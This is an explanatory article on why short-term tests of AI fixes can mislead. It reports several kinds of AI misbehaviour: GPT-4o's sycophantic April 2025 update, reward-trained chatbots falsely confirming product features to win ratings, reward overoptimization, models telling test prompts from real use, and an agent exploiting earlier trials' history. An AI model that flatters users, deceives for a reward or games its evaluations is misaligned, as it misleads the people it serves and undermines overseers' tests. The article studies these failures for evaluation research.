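# Short-term tests of fixes to AI systems and how the fixes perform later

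## What it means for a fix to an AI system to last

A fix to an AI system is a change its developer makes to correct a fault or improve the system's behaviour. The developer may retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, repair the software around it or alter the model's stored numbers directly. Developers usually test a fix for days or weeks and release it soon after, but a good early result does not always last. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instructed its coding assistant Claude Code to write shorter messages after weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. It withdrew the instruction four days after release because broader tests showed a drop, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The value of an early result depends on which part of the system the developer changed and how far beyond that change the developer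 tested.

### The parts a developer can change

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing a ChatGPT update, describes two steps in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, and developers score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

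The scores come from several reward signals at once. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. Each signal is a proxy, a quantity that developers can measure standing in for one that they care about, and the weights matter as much as the signals do. Take some invented numbers. A candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight and approval 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. At equal weights the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The accuracy score is exactly as good as it was before; it just counts for less. (Real reward schemes need not be simple averages, but the dependence on relative weight carries over.)

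Two other parts of an AI system, the system prompt and the harness, are outside the model. The system prompt is text the developer places before the user's conversation, with standing instructions on matters such as tone, length and tools. The harness is the software that feeds inputs to the model, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent (a model that takes actions over many steps) means evaluating the harness and the model together. A user who complains that the model has become worse may therefore be right that the product is worse, even if nobody has retrained the model.

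Developers also bundle several changes to a model into one update. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. For each, its staff tested many small adjustments independently, combined them and then evaluated the combination. A good result for one adjustment is evidence about how it works alongside whatever other changes were in the model during that test.

### What developers can learn before release

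An offline evaluation runs the system on a fixed set of prompts or tasks, without real users. A program, another model or a person grades the output. Because the tasks stay the same, developers can rerun them after every change. They keep some tasks that the system already handles purely as regression tests. The pass rate on these should be close to 100%, and any fall means that something has broken. Offline evaluations cover only the tasks that somebody thought of, and Anthropic warns of false confidence when those tasks do not match how people use the system.

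Expert testing is less formal. Experienced staff at OpenAI talk to each new model, in what they call "vibe checks", and can notice an odd manner that no score measures. A release manager then has to weigh their impressions against good test scores. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but as of May 2025 the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track progress.

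In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. Random assignment makes this the best of the pre-release tests at showing that the change *caused* a difference. Anthropic notes that gathering enough data takes days or weeks. The test also offers little explanation of why a metric changed, and the metric itself can be a poor measure of quality, because users can give a thumbs-up to a misleading answer that pleases them.

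### Five evaluation horizons

All these tests stop somewhere. The evaluation horizon is how far past the fix a test looks, and "far" can mean five different things.

Most obviously, a fix lasts if it keeps working as time passes. The model may stay the same while its users, their questions and the websites it consults all change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour through about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing system prompts in those months, so the passage of time may not explain all of the variation, but a rate measured in the first week is clearly not a reliable guide to the rate in the tenth.

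How well a fix survives further training or updating is better measured by the number and kind of changes than by the number of days, since a developer can put a model through several rounds in an afternoon. A fix might survive a year of use intact and then disappear in the next round of fine-tuning.

A lasting fix also has to hold up over the length of a session. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese-language models, the median safety score was about 9.5 on the first turn of a conversation, 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark in which a language model plays a child asking five questions in a row, found that answers often got worse over the conversation even where single-turn scores were high. Williams and colleagues, however, saw no meaningful gain in preliminary experiments when they simulated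 several turns instead of one. Their test conversations came from real use, and many would already have included earlier turns, so this result can be consistent with the other two. A test needs to cover the later part of a conversation, whether the earlier turns are simulated or come from real use.

The number of uses matters because a fault too rare to appear in testing can still appear daily once millions of people use the system. An agent is also less likely to succeed every time as the number of attempts grows. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row.

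Finally, an answer has consequences for the user after the conversation ends. A flight-booking agent can tell a user that the flight is booked, and the user can rate that message highly, even though the airline's database has no reservation. For this reason, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. Checking a database takes a moment, but finding out whether advice about a job or an illness turned out well may take months, and by then the rating has long been part of the training data.

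### Late discovery, decay and delayed side effect

A fix can disappoint in at least three ways. The names used for them here are this reference's working terms, not established ones.

*Late discovery* means that the fault was present at release but the early test could not reveal it. *Decay* means that the fix worked at first, but later training, further edits or changed conditions weakened it. A *delayed side effect* is a new fault that the fix causes and that appears only later, or in a part of the system that the fix did not target.

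Late discovery, decay, and delayed side effects need different remedies. A developer can avoid late discovery by running a wider or larger test before release, and waiting is no substitute for that test. A larger test at release does not help with decay, so the developer has to repeat the original test after every later change. Delayed side effects call for tests of abilities the fix was not meant to change, along with a comparison that can show whether the fix caused the damage, such as a holdback (a random group of users who stay on the old version) or a soak period of limited use before full release.

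Suppose a developer has kept three copies of a system: one from before the fix, one released with the fix, and the current one. A new test finds a fault in the current copy, so the developer runs the same test on the release-day copy. If that copy has the fault too, this is a late discovery, and testing the oldest copy will show whether the fix introduced the fault or failed to remove it. If the release-day copy passes, the fault appeared after release. If it is the fault that the fix originally removed, the fix has decayed. If the fault is new, the developer can remove the fix from the current system and rerun the test. If the fault disappears, it was a delayed side effect of the fix.

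This works well for a line in a system prompt. It works much less well for a round of training, because nobody can simply remove training from a model, and restoring a saved copy doesn't restore the users or the web of a year ago. The categories can also overlap. The Claude Code instruction harmed a part of the system it was not meant to affect, and did so from the first day, so it belongs under both side effect and late discovery.

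### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a test contains n independent trials and the system fails none of them. If the true probability of failure on each trial is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons remember the rule, for any n above 30, when they read that an operation has had no complications so far. A record with no complications is compatible with zero risk and also with a risk of 3/n.

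The table applies the formula to a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that bound | Chance that the test misses a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5% |

So a test of 1,000 trials will miss this fault about nine times in ten, and at a million uses a day the fault will then appear about 100 times a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in the spring of 2025; if each had asked a single question, the fault would have appeared 50,000 times a week. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts typical evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with billions of queries a day in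 use. More trials help only up to a point. At probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, plain sampling takes an impractical amount of computation, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each prompt produces a bad response, which can be small without being zero, rather than recording whether one response was bad. They then extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small set to the most dangerous ones in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide where to look for problems, but a tenfold error is large when deciding whether to release a system.

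The rule of three also applies only to failures that the grader knows to look for. A thousand trials without a dangerous answer about chemistry put no limit on how often the system might flatter users. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) study when a developer can stop looking for new kinds of failure. They tested their method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, after sorting the failures into 538 categories with a language model's help. Even assuming that every failure label was correct, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing an unseen kind of failure.

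What a clean test record shows about deployment also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must pass four milestones to complete a harmful task and that failed all ten test attempts at each milestone. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps its progress.

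### Why test prompts are seldom an independent sample

The calculation for the 1-in-10,000 fault is valid only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of requests as real use. Test sets rarely meet either condition.

Laboratory trials are often not independent. Anthropic describes trials that fail together because they share a memory limit, and cases where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history left by earlier trials. Repeating prompts causes a less obvious version of the same problem. Running 50 prompts 20 times each yields 1,000 results, but if the fault depends mainly on what the user asks, the developer has sampled only 50 requests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 6% than to 0.3%.

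The mix of requests is usually wrong because developers choose prompts that are difficult, severe, or similar to something that went wrong before. Such prompts suit stress-testing but give a poor estimate of how often a model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused problems before predicted the direction of the change in 7 cases, about what chance would give. A uniform sample of recent conversations, with the new model writing the next reply, predicted it in 12, a wide gap, though the number of cases is small.

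Test prompts also tend to look like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify records of its own earlier work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The evaluation records therefore contained recognisable cues, often as plain as an exam-style question. This does not show that the cues changed the model's behaviour, but a developer cannot safely assume that they did not.

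Using real conversations removes much of the selection problem but leaves other problems. Li and colleagues point out that beta testers may bring different tasks from the eventual public, and that past tasks may differ from future ones. Their method can correct for such a difference only if the developer knows how large it is, which is plausible when the developer chose the test tasks but much less so when the public has not yet used the system. Rare faults can also go undetected. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate its replay method can detect at about one in 200,000 messages, and a fault just below that rate could still occur almost five times a day in a system handling a million messages daily. A small A/B test has the advantage that users bring their own questions and do not know what the developer is worried about,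 but it mostly records whether they liked the answer at the time.

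## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which passed its tests and was withdrawn within days

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Its staff spent two days watching early usage and feedback. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version. The process took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

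The fault was sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. In its long post of 2 May, OpenAI used the word broadly to cover flattery as well as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. When one user asked, mockingly, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Fortune magazine described a screenshot in which the model enthusiastically encouraged someone who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet".

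### What OpenAI had changed

The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, fresher data, and changes to memory, the feature that carries details from a user's past conversations into new ones. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had a sensible reason to want this signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, so a thumbs-up is harder to interpret.

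OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the teams that examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI made this diagnosis within days and called it an early assessment. It could have tested the diagnosis by retraining the model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two versions, but neither of its posts gives such a comparison. The role of memory is even less certain, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that memory is hard to test because the developer would need invented users, with invented histories, covering the whole range of normal use.

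### What each test reported

Engineers had produced many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. OpenAI released the version that stood out in the A/B test, known internally as HH.

The update's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. Testing for sycophancy was already possible, since Anthropic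 had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note.

The safety evaluations had a different gap, because they focused on malicious users and on high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. The model could pass every one of them and still tell a well-meaning person with a bad business plan to go ahead.

In the A/B test, users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Nothing suggests that OpenAI measured this badly, but flattery can raise both numbers, and the test had no separate measure that would fall as flattery increased. The test also compared whole bundles of changes, so HH may have won partly for reasons other than flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions, some of them after talking to a chatbot. When the researchers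 instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual, participants rated it slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

Only the expert testers noticed anything wrong, and accounts of what they noticed differ. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though some testers worried about tone and style and some thought the model "felt" slightly off. The Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the Times is right, OpenAI already knew what was wrong and lacked only a rule allowing the testers' judgement to stop a release.

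In both accounts, OpenAI had favourable measurements but an unfavourable impression of the update, and released it because of the measurements. It later called this the wrong decision. Lambert estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of signals, nearly all of which looked good here. He argues that researchers tend to trust a measurement over a hunch because they spend their careers improving measurable scores.

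### A short horizon or a missing measure

In its first post, published just after the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI put more emphasis on missing evaluations and on its decision to overrule the testers, an explanation that calls for different remedies.

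The tests probably didn't miss the fault because they were too short, since it appeared within a weekend. It was plain in single replies like the one about the cereal cafe, and experienced testers had sensed it before release. A longer A/B test with the same measures would probably not have helped. Daily return already measures more than the response to a single answer, and HH did well on it, so a few more weeks of data might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A sycophancy score on a modest set of ordinary prompts would have had a much better chance of exposing the problem.

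Scale played some part, because full release put the model in front of OpenAI's most vocal users, who complained at once. But the people in the A/B test had used the same model. OpenAI was looking at aggregate figures for that group, which can rise even when a minority of users is appalled, and only after the release could it read what that minority thought.

Short-term feedback probably helped to cause the sycophancy. A user who gave the cereal cafe answer a thumbs-up and then opened the cafe might rate the answer differently a year later, and a reward based on that later rating might have discouraged the flattery. But the fault got through testing because OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy and discounted its testers' concerns, so it counts as a late discovery.

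Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a late-March update, known as GG, which was itself sycophantic. The day before the rollback began, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the flattery that HH had added but left GG's in place for hundreds of millions of users.

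Time matters more for GG, because its fault was milder and easier to miss. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The Times eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. There is no comparison group to show how many of these crises would have happened with a less agreeable model. OpenAI's remark about interactions evolving over time best fits this kind of harm, which can build up over weeks of use.

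### What OpenAI promised to change

In the post of 2 May, OpenAI undertook to:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only a proxy or a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good;
- add an opt-in "alpha" phase to some updates, so that interested users can give direct feedback before launch;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
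- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and make sycophancy evaluations part of the release process;
- test more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In the earlier post, OpenAI had also promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is the only commitment that directly addresses the time horizon. The 2 May list mostly covers what to measure and whose judgment to trust, and it sets no minimum length for a test.

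### Whether the correction lasted

OpenAI tried a more thorough fix with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that changing a system prompt is easy but affects a model's output less than further training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training.

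OpenAI then published the kind of measurement that had been missing in April. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower, and its slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In random samples of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paid users. In this case, the fixed test was a good guide to the change among real users, at least in the first days.

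OpenAI trained the model on one sycophancy score and judged it by another. If the graders behind the two scores miss the same kinds of sycophancy, the model can improve on both while remaining sycophantic in those ways. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, similarly objects that the training may teach a model to flatter people without their noticing, which would be an improvement in the short term but more dangerous later. The comparison is also with the August version of GPT-4o, so it doesn't measure how much sycophancy the April rollback had removed.

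Independent researchers also found improvement, but the level of harmful behaviour they measured was less reassuring. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, pseudo-science or delusional ideas. The researchers tested the models both in ChatGPT, with people copying messages across by hand, and through the API, which lets other software call a model. Two people checked every reply for sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice, as well as helpful behaviours such as pushing back, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

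In ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was three times GPT-5's. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one point per turn on the sycophancy scale, equivalent to a mild instance in almost every reply or a strong one in every third. It was also more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. These conversations are much harder than ordinary ones, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's figures. The sample is small, with 14 conversations in each condition, and the graders agreed only moderately. The researchers also used temporary chats, which exclude memory, a feature OpenAI suspected of making sycophancy worse.

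GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. Most researchers test through the API because it is cheap and easy to automate, so a published score may apply to a version of the model that few people use.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October with results from mid-August on the same 14 opening prompts. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, and roughly the reverse in October. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, which suggests that the difference came from GPT-5 and not from the test. One plausible cause is an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, which reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). By October, anyone relying on the August test would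 have greatly overestimated GPT-5's harmful behaviour.

The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had won on several measures, including daily return.

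Later measurements do not suggest that sycophancy has disappeared. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies, in addition to the GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 models used in their experiment, and counted the arguments for and against what the user was inclined to do. Every model gave more arguments in favour, and they found no significant trend in this imbalance since 2024. The count measures a less obvious kind of sycophancy than the flattery of April 2025, because a reply can leave out most of the objections without containing any praise.

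The hardest of these tests for a recent OpenAI model is by Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*. In each of 390 scenarios, a simulated user presses for a favourable answer over five messages, and a language model judges the transcript. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the scenarios, close to the best result among the eight models tested. The worst model failed 64.4%. The researchers had favoured scenarios that another model had failed, so the figure is not an estimate of how often Astra flatters people in ordinary use. Across all eight models, 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the first reply, so a test of only one reply would have missed them.

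OpenAI has since added simulated long conversations to its safety tests. It found GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant in these, but it measured the share of replies that complied with its safety policies, which is not the same as sycophancy. Each group of researchers defined and measured sycophancy differently, so their figures cannot be combined to show a trend. None of these tests includes the version withdrawn in April 2025, and none compares GPT-5 with GPT-6 Astra. The evidence indicates that sycophancy fell substantially from GPT-4o to GPT-5 but remains a problem under pressure in 2026.

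Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a quick repair like the one OpenAI made that Sunday night. A system prompt telling Astra to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy failures from 27.4% to 3.1%, a much larger effect than OpenAI's remark about system prompts would suggest. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios, which tested whether the model acknowledged users' feelings and respected their choices, failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed this increase. A third prompt, which asked for both warmth and accuracy, reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without making the model colder, though the researchers had tuned it by hand against the same scoring rules they used to judge it.

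## Reward tuning on immediate ratings and on ratings given after the outcome

The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's training came from immediate ratings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of a shopping chatbot, one trained on ratings that customers gave straight after the conversation and the other on ratings that customers gave after seeing how the purchase turned out. When 200 people tried the chatbots, they were about equally satisfied with both at first. Once buyers learned what they had bought, the regret rate was 64% with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 23% with the other.

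### From a customer's rating to a trained chatbot

In the main task, a customer wants a product with one essential feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop has three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has the full list of features, but the customer has to ask about them. Some features are unspecified even in the chatbot's list, so the honest answer is sometimes that the information is missing. Two other tasks, on restaurants and online courses, work the same way.

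Training on immediate ratings is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though here a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the human. It has four steps:

1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. The customer chooses the shop with the more satisfactory service.
3. From 10,000 such comparisons, the researchers fit a reward model, which scores conversations so that the preferred one tends to score higher. If two conversations score r₁ and r₂, the first wins with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning.
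4. An algorithm called PPO carries out the reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores. The researchers also tried DPO, which adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) adds one step between the purchase and the comparison and leaves the rest of the training the same. In this step, a language model acting as a world model simulates what happens next, and the customer finds out, for example, that the television doesn't have 8K after all. The customer learns only about the item they chose in *partial hindsight*, but gets the full information in *oracle hindsight*.

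An invented example shows why the extra step matters. Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, the chatbot's list leaves out one television's resolution, and 40% of such televisions turn out to have 8K. Count a suitable purchase as 1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no purchase as 0. Buying the television is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so a customer who is told that the resolution isn't listed does not buy it and gets 0. If the chatbot instead falsely confirms that the television has 8K, and the customer becomes 95% sure, the purchase seems to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A customer who rates the conversation right away will therefore reward the false answer. The purchase is still worth only −0.2 on average, so customers who rate the conversation after the television arrives will, on average, rate it negatively.

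Liang and colleagues make the same argument in terms of two expectations. An immediate rating depends on what the customer believes about the product, which the chatbot can change by talking, while a hindsight rating depends on what the world model predicts. Researchers can leave the conversation out of the world model's input, so that the chatbot can't improve the simulated television by praising it.

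### Satisfaction and usefulness after training

The researchers measured usefulness with a score they call true utility. An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. For example, a customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable 8K television scores 0.77 when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438.

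The experiments used two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. With Llama-2-7B and PPO, training on immediate ratings raised the simulated customers' satisfaction to the equivalent of 4.9 out of 5, while average utility fell to −0.71. Because no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. Partial hindsight led to lower satisfaction, 3.8, but higher utility, 0.18. Training on immediate ratings did less damage with DPO than with PPO, though utility was still −0.51. Satisfaction rose steadily during training on immediate ratings as utility fell, so a developer who tracked only satisfaction would have missed the decline in utility.

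The test with people used two chatbots, both copies of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, with 100 participants assigned to each. Each participant went through one shopping scenario, decided whether to buy, and then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and all participants gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
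|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, so an A/B test that stopped there would have shown no clear difference between the two chatbots. People's first ratings correlated significantly with the true utility of their decisions for the chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. How far an early rating can be trusted therefore depended on how the model had been trained.

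Training on immediate ratings also affected behaviour on tasks unrelated to shopping. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B only on shopping conversations, then gave it general tests. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark for recognising invented information, its accuracy was 57% before fine-tuning, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training on hindsight ratings.

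### How far a simulated outcome can stand in for a real one

Shopping is easy to simulate because the facts that decide the outcome are in a table, and the world model only has to work out whether the chosen item has the required feature. For a question this simple, even a rough simulation was much better than none. When Liang and colleagues used a much weaker world model, the same Llama-2-7B model they were training, utility with PPO was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the stronger world model and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

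They argue more generally that an inaccurate world model need not give the chatbot a reason to deceive, because the model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. This seems too strong. The chatbot cannot change the simulated outcome of a purchase by what it says, but it can still persuade the customer to make a purchase that the world model overvalues. In the television example, suppose the world model wrongly assumes that 60% of the unspecified televisions have 8K. A lie that leads to a purchase then earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in the simulation, against 0 for honesty, while real customers still lose 0.2 on average. The same could happen with career advice if the world model is too optimistic about people who quit their jobs, and there is no table to check that model against.

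Partial hindsight can also fail to reveal that the chatbot left out a cheaper option. In the paper's dishwasher example, the customer needs adjustable racks, and two of the options have them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentions only the $950 one. A customer who buys it will learn that the racks adjust and have no reason to complain, although the utility is only 0.81. Oracle hindsight would expose the omission, but people seldom learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The human study had a similar gap, since people who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating.

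The simulated customer also stands in for a real one. To check this, the researchers asked 30 people to evaluate each of ten scenarios from the training set. The language model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are encouraging, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, they are compatible with disagreement in about a quarter of all scenarios. Majority votes also leave out the people who disagreed, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different users.

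A simulation must also run far enough ahead. The paper derives a bound on the error that comes from stopping after N steps:

error ≤ γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards at one step, and γ, the discount factor, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Suppose the reward at every step is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the total can be at most 10, and the bound is 9.0 with no hindsight, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. With γ = 0.99, where distant consequences count for more, the total can reach 100 and the bound after 50 steps is still 60. A short simulation is therefore adequate for a decision about buying a television but could leave out most of what matters in a decision about a career or a marriage. The bound covers only the steps that the simulation omits, not mistakes in the steps it includes.

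The paper describes the participants' second rating as a measure of long-term satisfaction, but the median session lasted just under five minutes. Participants were paid $1.10 and did not get a television to use afterwards. The experiment gives good evidence that learning an outcome changes people's ratings, and that training on such ratings changes a chatbot. It gives weaker evidence about outcomes that take months to arrive. A developer can estimate those statistically from early measurements, though this too requires some past cases in which the outcome is known.

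### When the true reward rises first and falls later

In the shopping experiments, utility fell throughout training on immediate ratings, so anyone measuring it would have noticed the problem early. Earlier work describes a case that is harder to detect, in which tuning helps at first and does harm only later, so even a correct early measurement is misleading.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. They treated its scores as the truth and called them "gold" scores. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, then tuned a language model to score well on the proxies. This let them compare the proxy score with the gold score at each stage of tuning.

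They measured the amount of tuning by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the tuned model behaves exactly like the starting model and grows as their behaviour diverges. For each response that the tuned model produces, take the logarithm of its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. As an example, take a question with two possible answers, one flattering and one candid. If tuning raises the chance of the flattering answer from 10% to 90%, the divergence is

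0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

R is the true reward, measured from zero at the start, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant a determines the initial gain, and b determines how strongly further tuning offsets that gain. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.3.

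| d | KL divergence (d²) | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 900 | −0.6 |

A developer who checks at d = 5 sees only the rise. If tuning continues to d = 20, the model is worse than it was at that check, and by d = 30 it is worse than before tuning began.

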